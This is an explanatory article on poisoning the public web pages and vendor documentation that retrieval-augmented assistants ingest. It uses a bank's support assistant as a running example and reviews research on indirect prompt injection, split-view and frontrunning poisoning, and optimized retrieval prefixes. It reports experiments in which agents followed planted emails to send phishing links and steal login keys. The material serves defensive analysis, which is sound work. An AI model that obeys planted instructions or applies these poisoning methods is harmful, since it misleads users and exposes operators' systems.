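# Poisoning third-party documentation and public web pages that retrieval systems ingest

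## How outside documents enter a retrieval system

A large language model produces text from patterns it learned in training, so it lacks information that appeared later, such as a fee table that a company changed this morning. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard solution. A search program finds passages relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model then answers from those passages. The operator can update the corpus at any time without retraining the model.

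Operators seldom write all the documents that their retrieval systems ingest. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) lists public web pages, third-party crawlers and uploaded files among the sources that an operator may not fully control. Anyone who can change one of those sources can change the text that another organisation's model receives, without access to that organisation's computers. Researchers call this poisoning when it is done deliberately.

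For example, a bank might buy its card processing from a vendor that publishes its documentation, including fees, error codes and refund rules, on the open web. The bank runs a support assistant for customers and branch staff, and the assistant's software collects the vendor's pages again every night to keep its answers current. On most nights, nobody at the bank reads what changed in those pages.

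### From a web page to an answer

Suppose one of the pages covers refunds. Before the assistant can use it, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages and follows their links) has to find it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one. According to its *Web Crawler* manual, a customer enters up to ten starting addresses or up to three sitemaps (files listing a site's pages). The crawler follows links from there, two levels deep by default and ten at most. The refund page gets into the bank's corpus because the vendor's documentation links to it, so nobody at the bank has to choose it.

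By default this crawler stays on the starting site and under the starting path, but a customer can extend it to subdomains and have it collect attachments such as PDFs. AWS's *Use a web crawler as a data source* describes a related product whose crawler fetches any supported document a page links to, even one on another domain. If the vendor's refund page links to a PDF on a consultant's server, the consultant also supplies text to the bank's assistant.

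The system then extracts the text from each page. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, has a crawler that feeds its AI agent, Fin. According to Sher in *Sync and manage websites*, the crawler removes navigation menus, headers, footers, pop-up windows, scripts and inline images by default, and customers can set it to click on collapsed sections and capture the text inside. The extracted text can therefore lack the banner that visitors see at the top of the page and include a paragraph that few of them ever expand.

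The software then splits the text into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. It does this partly because embedding models, the programs used in the next step, accept limited input. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because chunks are retrieved separately, the system may retrieve a paragraph without the note at the top of its page marking the page as out of date. Chunks can be short. Zhurekbay and colleagues limited the attacker in their experiments to a single document of at most 100 words, which they consider within the range of an ordinary chunk.

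The embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The system then stores the embedding in an index alongside the text. Ingestion is the whole process, from collecting the documents to storing them in the index.

Nothing more happens until a customer asks, "Where is my refund?" The same embedding model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the system compares it with the stored ones. Chang and colleagues use cosine similarity, which they describe as the most widely used measure:

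$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The result runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists. With toy lists of two numbers each, a question at (1, 0) scores 0.8 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 against a chunk at (0, 1). The system keeps the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, and passes only these to the model. Chang and colleagues set k to five in their experiments. The score measures how close a chunk's subject is to the question's and ignores who wrote the chunk and whether it is true. The attacker's first obstacle is this ranking, since a planted passage has no effect unless it outranks enough legitimate chunks to reach the top-k.

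Finally the software assembles the model's input: the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the selected chunks, and the customer's question. Zhurekbay and colleagues write the whole arrangement as

$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K))$$

where q is the question, K the corpus, R_k the retriever that returns k passages, G the model and a the answer. The bank controls R and G. It controls K only in part, and the vendor's words come in through K.

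If the bank has connected the assistant to other software, the model can produce, instead of an answer, a request to open a dispute or send an email, which the software then carries out. Chang and colleagues give the examples of coding assistants that look up interface documentation to fix bugs and company agents that consult logs before restarting a failed machine. A bad passage in such a system can lead to an action that no person reviews.

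Ingesting outside documents is an ordinary product feature. In *Add your content for Fin AI Agent*, Sher invites customers to use support content "from another public website". According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base now supports automatic sync scheduling* (2026), customers of that service can schedule daily, weekly or monthly updates for every built-in connector, whereas until September 2026 they had to start each update by hand or build their own scheduler.

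The vendors set some limits on which sites a customer may index. AWS tells customers to crawl only their own pages or pages they are authorized to crawl, and the bank can get that authorization by asking the payment vendor. Intercom refuses to connect some very popular sites, including Wikipedia. According to Google Cloud's *Turn on advanced website indexing*, Google's equivalent product builds its own index of a site only after someone has verified the domain, so the bank would presumably need the vendor's help. But none of these limits involves checking the text that a site serves on a particular night.

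### Who holds the text, and when it can change

The bank's nightly job updates a stored corpus. The vendor controls the wording, and the bank's copy changes only when the job runs. AWS's *Sync a data source* describes the daily option as one run at an off-peak time that the system picks. After the first full crawl, each run processes only documents that have been added, changed or deleted. If the vendor's refund page changes at six in the evening, the assistant will be answering from the new version by the next morning.

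Corrections also have to wait for the next run, unless someone at the bank starts one by hand. Even if the vendor repairs a malicious edit immediately, the bank's assistant keeps using the bad copy until then. Fin usually updates about once a week, so the delay can be several days. Sher notes that synced pages are read-only inside Intercom and have to be edited at the source, so Fin's operators can't repair them, but they can switch a page off for the agent. Storing a copy does give the operator time, since they could inspect the text between the crawl and the first customer's question.

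Live search removes that interval. The assistant sends a query to a search engine or opens a page while the user waits, so the site's owner can change the text until the moment of the request. The search engine determines which pages appear in the results. Some products, such as Google's basic website search, fall between a stored index and live search. Google Cloud's *Refresh web pages using automatic and manual refresh* states that the customer's index is as fresh as Google Search, so Google controls when it is updated.

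Site owners have begun to write for these automated readers. The main convention is llms.txt, a plain-text file that a website publishes to guide AI systems to and through its content. Howard (2024) reports in *The /llms.txt file, v2* (revised August 2026) that thousands of sites now publish one, most often for software documentation. An agent reads the short file first, then follows its links to the pages it needs, which can be on other sites. Anyone who can publish content at a path can provide an llms.txt for that path (Howard, 2024), so on a shared host many people may be able to provide one.

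The blog ai.rud.is checked a July 2026 list of 100 influential cybersecurity companies for llms.txt files and found them at about a third. Delinea's has a section headed "Instructions for AI Agents". Cisco's server refused its llms.txt to a browser and to every AI agent identity the blogger tried, but sent it to a plain command-line program. That looks like an accident of bot filtering, but a site owner could do the same on purpose to show one text to people and another to models.

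The bank's programmers also reach the vendor's documentation through a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and can edit files, run commands and install packages. The agent needs information about how the vendor's payment interface works. Many such agents get this information from a documentation service, which gathers the documentation of many software projects and serves it on request. The connection usually runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes MCP as an open standard for two-way connections between data sources and AI tools, in which whoever has the data runs an MCP server and the AI application connects to it as a client. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month and that Anthropic's directory lists over 950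 servers.

Context7, a documentation service of this kind, offers agents two tools. The first turns a loose name ("the vendor's payments library") into an exact identifier, and the second takes the identifier and a question and returns matching documentation. The project's maintainers write the text, Context7 stores a copy and chooses the excerpt, and sometimes an outside contributor added the project to the service. Context7 states in its public disclaimer that community members contribute the projects and that it can't guarantee the accuracy, completeness or security of the documentation. Maintainers who verify ownership with Context7 gain control over how the service parses and presents their library. The bank's agent acts on the result, but the bank has no copy of the documentation to inspect.

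Context7 refreshes its copies of popular libraries more often. As its *Keeping Libraries Fresh* explains, each request makes the service check the age of its copy and start a refresh in the background if the copy is too old. The limit is one day for the 100 most popular libraries, 15 days for the top 1,000, 30 for the top 5,000 and 45 for the rest, with ten more days for material from websites or llms.txt files. A poisoned page in a popular project could therefore reach agents within about a day, and disappear as quickly once someone fixes it. In an obscure project, the bad copy might stay for weeks, or longer if no one requests the library.

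### Why text on a page can act as a command

Retrieved documents pose a greater risk because a model may follow instructions in them rather than treat them purely as material to consult. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) were the first to explain why, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that an attacker could leave instructions in a web page or document and wait for somebody else's model to retrieve them, an attack they named indirect prompt injection. Researchers had previously assumed that a person trying to hijack a model would be the one typing to it.

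The weakness lies in the form of the input. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, describe the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message as one stream of tokens, with no mechanism at run time that separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. A database, by contrast, can take a customer's name as a value in a separate slot, where it cannot run as a command. Developers can put markers around each part of a language model's input and train the model to give the operator's part priority. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this training helps, but the priority is a learned tendency, which the right wording can sometimes overcome.

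The sorting is harder still because legitimate documents also contain instructions. A programmer wants a coding agent to follow the steps in an installation guide, and Delinea, in its section for AI agents, legitimately asks them to prefer one file format over another. Ignoring every imperative sentence in retrieved documents would protect a model from injection, but it would also prevent the model from doing much of its work.

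Greshake and colleagues tried the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot at the time, and on mock applications built around GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open, so they hid instructions in HTML comments, which browsers do not display. The chatbot followed them, even when they were prompts that made it end the conversation if a user typed them directly. In a mock search application, a comment hidden in a page about Albert Einstein contained an instruction to search for a particular keyword, and that search returned a second, longer set of instructions.

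They also outlined an attack through documentation, in which an attacker changes the public documentation of a popular code repository, a developer downloads the package, and a code-completion tool adds the altered text to the model's input. Their trials with GitHub Copilot, one such tool, worked in small examples but were very sensitive to the surrounding code, and the effect dropped sharply in larger programs.

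These demonstrations on 2023 models establish that a model can follow instructions on a web page, but the paper reports no success rates. For ethical reasons, the team planted nothing on the public web, so the paper also does not measure how often such a page would rank in real search results and reach a model.

### False statements, and two attacks that look similar

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker plants a false statement for the model to repeat, so the planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction. Suppose the vendor's refund page promises refunds within ten business days, and someone changes it to say that refunds now take sixty days and that the ten-day figure on older pages is out of date. The assistant retrieves the paragraph and repeats it. The claim about older pages resembles a technique that Zhurekbay and colleagues tested, in which the planted passage names the correct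 answer and then denies it. They count an attack as successful when the model's response contains the attacker's chosen answer.

The model in this case is working as intended, because operators adopt RAG so that fresh documents will override what the model learned in training. Zhurekbay and colleagues note that models often follow a retrieved passage over that training if the passage is coherent and presented as authoritative. A strong model may detect the conflict when a passage contradicts a well-known fact, but it probably has nothing to check one payment vendor's refund terms against. A filter that looks for suspicious commands won't help either, because the passage contains none.

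Researchers use the term "poisoning" loosely. Ahmed and colleagues apply "knowledge base poisoning" to documents that carry hidden instructions, while Zhurekbay and colleagues treat their false-answer attack as distinct from prompt injection. The second usage is more helpful because the two attacks call for different defences, but the distinction is harder to apply to technical documentation. In a poisoned document, "Install this package first" is both a false statement about what the software requires and an instruction to a coding agent.

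Training-data poisoning changes the model itself. The attacker plants text that a developer later trains a model on, and this alters the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. The attack takes effect only after the next training run, but it can then reach everyone who uses that model, and it persists after the original page is gone. A poisoned refund page doesn't change the bank's model and affects only questions that retrieve it. The assistant usually recovers once the bank deletes the chunk, but one with long-term memory may not. Greshake and colleagues got a mock application to save part of an injection in its notes, and it was infected again when the user asked it to read them in a later session.

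The attacker also does not break into the bank's systems. Altering the index directly would take a stolen password or a flaw in the bank's software, and the bank's security staff watch for both. In the attack that Zhurekbay and colleagues model, the adversary contributes one document upstream and has no access to the model, the retriever, the system prompt or the servers. The bank's crawler then ingests the document with the bank's own permissions, and the sync history shows a successful run.

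## Who can change a document before it is indexed

Threat analysis starts with who could write to a page that the bank's crawler will read, what that person would need, and whether the bank would see any sign of it. Because it relies on reasoning rather than measurement, it can show that a route is open, and sometimes what using it would require, but not how often anyone uses it. Zhurekbay and colleagues allow their attacker one document, which can be an edited public paragraph, a new indexed page or a changed entry in a knowledge base.

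The attacker also has to know which pages the assistant reads. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE maintains, lists two ways to find out: reading the operator's public documentation, or questioning the system and watching for references to outside sources. An assistant that links to its sources, as a good support assistant should, reveals these pages in one conversation.

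### The routes

The vendor itself can plant the text. Because it owns the page, it needs no stolen password and leaves no trace of an intrusion. It might slant its manual to steer the bank's staff towards a paid add-on, or add a paragraph that only makes sense as an instruction to other companies' AI assistants. The text will pass every authenticity check because it really does come from the vendor. The bank can compare each night's copy with the previous night's and ask the vendor about unannounced changes, such as new refund terms.

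A well-behaved publisher may also change owners. According to webhosting.today (2026), a hosting trade publication, a little-known operator bought polyfill.io, a domain from which more than 100,000 websites loaded code, along with its GitHub account in February 2024. By June, the service was injecting malicious redirects into those sites. That attack delivered code rather than documentation, but I see no reason a manual couldn't change hands just as quietly.

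Many documentation sites accept text from strangers. An attacker needs at most an account to edit a wiki. If a project keeps its manual in a public code repository, the attacker can submit a pull request (a proposed change that a maintainer accepts or rejects), and a busy maintainer may accept it without careful review. Some documentation services, such as Context7, also let outsiders register projects. Wikis and repositories keep a public history of who changed what and when, so the retrieval system's operator has better evidence here than for most other routes of attack. But a crawler that collects the finished page usually doesn't collect its history, so the operator has to look it up separately.

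An outsider can also take over the vendor's account, its web server or the software that writes its pages. When webhosting.today surveyed hosting-industry domains in June 2026, it found 110 that published an llms.txt file, and plugins for search-engine optimisation had generated 28 of those files. Anyone who compromised such a plugin could add a sentence to many companies' files at once. Attackers have already hijacked plugins for other purposes. In June 2024, five plugins on WordPress.org received backdoored updates after their developers reused passwords. webhosting.today knew of no tampered llms.txt files. The bank would see little sign of tampering, because the page would still come from the right address over a valid encrypted connection. Unless the vendor discovered the breach and announced it, about the only sign would be a sudden change in a page that had been stable for a year.

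If a vendor's refund page links to a PDF on a consultant's website and the consultant lets the domain registration expire, anyone can register the domain and serve a new PDF at the old address. A crawler that follows the link will collect the new PDF as if it were the original. Package names can be taken over in a similar way. According to MITRE, an attacker may recreate a package name on a public registry after the owner deletes or renames the package, and software that requests the old name without specifying a version may then download the attacker's files.

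Some names have never had an owner. A tutorial's author may make up a web address or package name as a placeholder, and a stranger can register it. Language models also generate names that don't exist, and ATLAS has an entry for attackers who collect these names and publish something under them. Different models sometimes generate the same name, so one registration can affect users of several models. The bank can do the most about this route for the least effort, by listing every domain its crawler touches, checking that each one still resolves, and looking up when it last changed owner.

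Whoever controls a server can also practice cloaking, which means sending crawlers a different page from the one people see. Because this requires control of the site, it mostly serves to hide an attack that came in by one of the other routes. A single check of the name the visiting software gives for itself can be enough, and webhosting.today reports that the security firm SPLX fooled AI search products this way in October 2025. A bank employee who opens the page in a browser to check a strange answer will find nothing wrong, so the check has to start from the stored copy. Comparing that copy with one fetched through an unrelated network will catch crude cloaking, but it will also raise false alarms because many honest sites vary their pages by country or device.

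Finally, an attacker can write a new page that ranks well instead of changing an existing one. For *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) wrote false guides to security vulnerabilities to test whether AI security agents would act on them. Each guide took roughly 30 to 60 minutes to write. This attack fails if the bank's crawler stays on the vendor's site, but an assistant with live search is very vulnerable to it. The sign to look for is an unfamiliar domain in the assistant's retrieval log.

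A new page works best where little else exists on the subject. Park and colleagues used challenges whose write-ups are mostly in Korean, with few competing ones in English, and in their end-to-end tests they withheld correct write-ups where necessary to limit competition. Their results therefore describe attacks on topics that few other pages cover. An error code that a large payment vendor introduced this morning might well be such a topic, but the vendor's refunds hardly would be, since there must be hundreds of pages about them.

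### Edits timed around the crawl

When someone at the bank approves a page, they approve only the version that exists that day. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an attacker can exploit the gap between review and download. They looked at collections of web data for training models, where the gap takes two forms.

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainer collects the images once, when compiling the list, and each later user downloads them again. Whoever owns an address by then can replace the image those users get, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. They looked for lapsed domains in ten such datasets and found that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of them, a share that earlier research had found sufficient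 for some attacks. One collection of about 747 million images took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of the images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, the team bought six lapsed domains per dataset and logged incoming requests, answering each with an error so that nobody received a bad image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out this attack. The one suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

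An attacker who can hold a page only for a few minutes needs good timing instead. Wikipedia publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and training datasets use these copies, because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. The copying software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

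Here t₀ is the start time of the present run, and the bracketed term is the time the previous run took to reach article i. If the previous run reached the article nine hours after starting and the present run starts at midnight, the attacker edits the article a little before nine in the morning. An editor may well revert the change soon afterwards, but the published copy permanently keeps the bad version. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

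"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the Wikipedia snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The researchers predicted when each article would be copied, and most of their predictions were right to within about half an hour. They also estimated from 18 months of edit records that about a third of reversions take more than an hour. For ethical reasons, they did not test the 6.5% figure with real edits. Rate limits and account bans would lower it, while repeated attempts on one chosen article would raise it. Most of the other languages they examined were easier targets than English, with the highest estimate at 25.3%.

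The split view applies fully to the bank, because its staff checked the vendor's site when they connected it and every nightly run since has relied on that one check. The percentages don't apply, because a training attack needs a certain share of an enormous dataset, whereas a retrieval attack needs only one passage that ranks high enough to be retrieved.

Timing matters less here than it does for Wikipedia's snapshots, because the snapshots are permanent and the bank replaces its copy at the next successful run. Suppose a false edit stays up for one hour and the crawler visits every 24 hours. If the attacker picks the hour at random, the edit has a 1 in 24 chance of being collected, and a collected edit then misinforms customers for 24 hours. That averages one hour of bad answers per edit, the same as if the assistant read the live page. An attacker who knows when the crawler comes gets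 the full 24 hours almost every time, or a full week if the crawl is weekly. AWS picks the hour of its daily run, which helps a little against a stranger editing a wiki, but someone who controls the server can learn the crawler's schedule from the access logs.

The false copy can also stay in the index for more than one crawl interval after the source is corrected. A crawl may fail, or the vendor may publish the corrected text at a new address and leave the old page up. Another site that the crawler visits may have copied the false paragraph. Deleting a passage from the index does not change what people and agents have already made from it, such as saved answers or code.

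Carlini and colleagues proposed a remedy for each attack. Against split views, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and users discard any file that no longer matches. This stops the attack but also discards many legitimate files. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, because sites often resize and re-encode pictures. The remedy suits the bank even less, because its nightly run is meant to pick up changes. The bank can use a fingerprint to detect that the fee table has changed, but not to determine whether the change is legitimate.

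To counter timed edits, Carlini and colleagues propose holding a snapshot back while editors catch the vandalism. By their figures, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that English Wikipedia's editors revert in time from 50% to 90%. The delay suits a community wiki with many watchful readers, but a vendor's manual may have none, and waiting would leave the bank quoting the previous day's fees. They offer no ready solution for the open web in general, because it has neither a trusted original to compare against nor a trusted editor to wait for.

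### The chain of conditions

An open route is only the beginning of a successful attack. The crawler has to admit the altered document, with probability a, and the planted passage has to survive extraction and splitting, with probability s. Both of these happen once per document. Then, for each question a customer asks, the system has to retrieve the passage (r), the model has to repeat or obey it (f), and the answer has to have some effect in the world (e), such as a customer giving up on a refund. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Over N questions, the chance of at least one such effect is

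$$P = a \cdot s \cdot \left(1-(1-r \cdot f \cdot e)^N\right)$$

The chance that a single question goes wrong is r·f·e. The chance that all N questions go right is (1 − r·f·e)^N, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − r·f·e)^N.

This example for the bank uses invented numbers: a = 0.5, s = 0.8, r = 0.1, f = 0.02 and e = 0.5, with customers asking 1,000 questions while the bad copy is in the index. Each question goes wrong with probability 0.001. If the passage is in the corpus, the chance of at least one effect is about 63%. Multiplying by a·s = 0.4 gives about 25%. The table varies these inputs.

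| Inputs | P |
|---|---|
| As above | 25% |
| 100 questions instead of 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 questions | 40% |
| Admission probability halved, to 0.25 | 13% |
| Model ten times more resistant (f = 0.002) | 4% |
| Model ten times more resistant, 10,000 questions | 25% |

The result never exceeds a·s, here 40%, however many questions the assistant receives. Heavy use can cancel out the benefit of a more resistant model. If resistance and the number of questions both increase tenfold, the result for the bank is unchanged. Keeping the document out of the index lowers the maximum, regardless of how many questions come in. This favors checking documents before they are indexed, at least for a busy assistant, but only to the extent that the formula is accurate.

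The formula also helps interpret experiments. In one of their set-ups, Park and colleagues gave the poisoned write-up directly to the agent, which amounts to setting a, s and r to one. A high success rate in such a test is evidence about f, and perhaps about e, but it is not an estimate of the chance that a planted page harms somebody.

The weakest assumption is that the outcome of each question is independent of the others, since a given passage may work nearly every time or hardly ever. Park and colleagues found that agents' adoption of false claims was "systematic rather than random", depending on what evidence the agent had for refuting them. In one challenge, the agent retrieved the false write-up but also had source code that contradicted it, and rejected the claim. In another, the claim concerned an outside component that the agent couldn't inspect, and the agent adopted it.

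If f = 0.02 means that 2% of such passages fool the model every time and the other 98% never do, P falls from 25% to about 0.8%, with the other numbers unchanged. But when an attack does succeed, it affects about 50 customers rather than one or two. The expected number of customers affected is 0.4 either way, so a bank can ignore the difference if it cares mostly about the average, but not if it fears a scandal.

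The steps also depend on one another. An attacker who controls the vendor's main refund page has a high a and a high r, while a stranger's new page may have neither. Averaging the two routes understates the danger of the first, so it makes more sense to run the formula separately for each. Hiding an instruction in an HTML comment makes a person less likely to notice it but text extraction more likely to remove it. N isn't fixed either, since one customer's complaint about a sixty-day refund may lead the bank to find and delete the page. P describes a single document, but an attacker can plant several.

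### How official catalogues classify the threat

Version 2026.07 of ATLAS sorts techniques by what the attacker aims to achieve at each stage, so an attack on the bank falls under several entries. Finding out that the assistant reads the vendor's manual is reconnaissance. Writing a passage to match customers' questions is resource development. Getting it into the index is "RAG Poisoning", which MITRE files under persistence, the category for techniques that keep a foothold. If the passage carries an instruction and the model follows it, that is indirect prompt injection, which falls under execution. RAG Poisoning covers both false statements and malicious instructions. MITRE grades it "demonstrated", the middle of three grades, below "realized".

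Another ATLAS entry describes a passage that imitates a separate search result, with its own title, author and date. The model treats it as another document. The operator can't delete it directly because it has no entry of its own in the index.

ATLAS fits some of the routes above less well. It mentions expired domains as a risk to training datasets, the case Carlini and colleagues describe, but not to crawlers that feed a retrieval corpus. It classifies an agent reading a malicious page during a live search as "Drive-by Compromise", an older category from ordinary web security. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* describes content that an attacker places on the victim's own system for an agent's tool to fetch, so it doesn't quite fit a documentation service, which runs on somebody else's system.

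OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, classifies these attacks differently. The 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* puts instructions hidden in retrieved content under prompt injection, its first-ranked risk. A separate entry on data and model poisoning includes embedding data, and another on vector and embedding weaknesses covers retrieval systems and also mentions poisoning. The false refund paragraph could reasonably go under either of the last two. The categories in the research literature are no clearer. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses three: prompt injection, data poisoning and adversarial query manipulation.

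*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks starting from the attacker's capabilities. The relevant capability here is control over resources that a model takes in while running. NIST discusses poisoning a RAG system's knowledge base as a form of indirect prompt injection. Zhurekbay and colleagues treat the two as separate attacks, and a bank that follows NIST's label may guard only against injected commands.

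*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies, names three areas of risk: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (gradual change in the data a system receives). It adopts the terms split-view and frontrunning poisoning, and recommends hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. Of the four bodies, these agencies come closest to addressing the bank's question of who could have changed a page before the crawler fetched it. But their worked cases are training datasets, where a file that changes after review is a warning sign, whereas a change to the vendor's manual usually means only that the fee table has been updated.

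## Experiments on whether a planted page is retrieved

The formula for the bank included r, the chance that the system retrieves the planted passage for a given question, and the worked example used an assumed value of 0.1. Since 2024, researchers have measured retrieval rates from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how closely the planted text matches the question and how many good passages it has to outrank.

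### The score to beat

The system ranks chunks by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's. If a stranger adds a passage p to the index, it reaches the top-k for a question q when

$$\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(p)) > s_k(q)$$

where E is the embedding model and s_k(q) is the score of the k-th best legitimate chunk.

In this example, the retriever returns the two highest-scoring chunks (k = 2), and the question's embedding is (3, 4). Three legitimate chunks at (5, 12), (12, 5) and (0, 1) score 0.97, 0.86 and 0.80, so a planted passage must score above 0.86 to be retrieved. A planted command on an unrelated subject, at (1, 0), scores only 0.60 and never reaches the model. If the attacker adds a few words about the question's subject and the embedding moves to (4, 3), the score rises to 0.96, and the planted passage replaces the chunk that scored 0.86.

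An attacker who can't see the corpus doesn't know s_k(q). According to Chang and colleagues, finding a wording certain to beat an unknown score is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In practice, the attacker makes the similarity as high as possible and hopes that it is enough.

### Copying the question

Most later experiments use *PoisonedRAG* (2024) for comparison. Each of its planted texts had one part to get it retrieved and another to mislead the model with a false claim. In the black-box version, the retrieval part was a copy of the target question, and a language model wrote the misleading part. The researchers added five such texts per target question to the 2,681,468 legitimate texts in the corpus of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark. The model then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions.

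That result depends on assumptions that favor the attacker. The attacker knew the exact wording of each question, and the five planted texts could fill all five places in the model's input. The attack also uses whole texts and does not account for systems that split documents into chunks.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini in place of Google's PaLM 2, which was no longer available, and the success rate fell to 62%. The planted texts still dominated the retrieved set, so retrieval did not explain the drop, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the change of model.

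### Searching for a better prefix

Chang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which they planted only one item per question and its text was unrelated to the question. The item was a generic command to answer "Yes" to whatever the user asked. They took 100 questions from each of 11 corpora in BEIR, a standard collection of search benchmarks. The largest corpus held 8.8 million documents. For each question, they checked whether the planted item reached the top five results.

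On its own, the command never reached the top five results in any of the 11 corpora. Putting a copy of the question in front of it helped more in some corpora than in others. On ArguAna, a corpus of arguments, this worked for only about 20% of questions.

They then wrote a program to search for a better prefix. In each of 30 rounds, it draws 5,000 random ten-token strings, puts each one in front of the command, and uses the embedding model to measure how similar the result is to the question. It keeps the best fifth and makes the tokens at each position in those strings more likely in the next round. After the last round, it returns the best string, which doesn't have to make sense to a person. The technique is called the cross-entropy method and was originally used to simulate rare events.

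The program only needs to be able to send text to the embedding model, a service that several companies sell, and doesn't need access to the model's internals. The 150,000 requests for one question cost $0.21 with OpenAI's or Voyage AI's smaller models and $0.76 with a more expensive one from Alibaba. The program needs so few requests because many embedding models roughly average over the tokens in a text. Each token therefore contributes separately, regardless of order, and the program can improve the ten positions almost independently.

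Prefixes of five to ten tokens brought the command into the top five almost every time on seven of the 11 corpora. On ArguAna and MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, it took about 15 tokens to succeed more than 80% of the time. Chang and colleagues also tailored prefixes to eight embedding models, using FiQA, a corpus of financial questions. These prefixes succeeded for 90% to 100% of questions, and the larger and newer models were no safer.

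### Competition from good documents

Corpus size made no visible difference to these results, but the score of the fifth-best legitimate document mattered, because the planted page had to beat it. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, that score averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed.

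Zhang and colleagues tested how planted texts compete with correct ones by adding more correct, relevant texts to existing corpora. In the original Natural Questions corpus, only one of the top five retrieved texts is correct for most questions. A medium-sized addition cut the *PoisonedRAG* attack's success rate from 62% to 11%, and a large one cut it to 3%. An attack that describes the correct answer as out of date held up better, falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

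A bank could therefore protect a common question fairly well by having several good pages about it. The protection is weaker when one vendor wrote all those pages, since whoever controls the vendor's site can change them all.

### From retrieval to effect

Chang and colleagues also tested how open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families responded to the retrieved command on all 11 corpora. The share of questions answered "Yes" ranged from 10% to 100%, and was at least 70% in slightly over half of the combinations of model and corpus. They describe the success rate as "often close to 1", which somewhat overstates these results.

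To test agents, Chang and colleagues used the email archive of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and planted one malicious email for each of ten ordinary questions. With an optimised prefix, the email reached the top five results nearly every time. A single agent running on GPT-4o emailed a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 92% of trials, but ran the attacker's script in only 4%. In a team of agents, where one reads email and another runs code, the script stole the user's login keys in 72% of trials, and in 80% when the email also contained a copy of the question. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code never sees the email and accepts the request because it comes from another agent in the team.

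The optimised prefix mattered less here than in the benchmark tests. With GPT-4o, copying the question was enough to put the email in the top five every time in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, it worked 56% of the time, partly because agents often reword a question before searching.

### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

The near-perfect results assume that the attacker tunes the prefix on the same embedding model that the victim uses. An attacker who edits a wiki usually doesn't know which embedding model the bank's assistant uses. Chang and colleagues therefore tested each model's prefixes against the other seven, again on FiQA. The table averages their results. Every underlying figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten questions per pairing, so small differences mean little.

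| Embedding model | Success against this model of prefixes tuned on the other seven | Success against the other seven of prefixes tuned on this model |
|---|---|---|
| GTE | 46% | 64% |
| Contriever | 34% | 56% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 91% | 59% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 87% | 59% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 81% | 60% |
| Voyage AI | 50% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 71% |
| Alibaba (Qwen v4) | 81% | 61% |

The victim's model matters much more than the one the attacker tunes on. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model transferred best. Chang and colleagues report an average of 74% for them, but this includes tests against OpenAI's own model, and the average without those is 71%. OpenAI's model was also the hardest target. Prefixes tuned on Contriever, an older open model, never worked against it. The paper's text gives 10% for prefixes tuned on the smallest Qwen3 model and used against OpenAI's, but the results grid seems to show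 10% for the largest Qwen3 model and 30% for the smallest.

Chang and colleagues conclude that an attacker probably has to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the victim uses. That seems right for a target like OpenAI's model, but the average success rate across all 56 pairings of different models is 61%, which is high enough for an attacker who can tolerate some failures.

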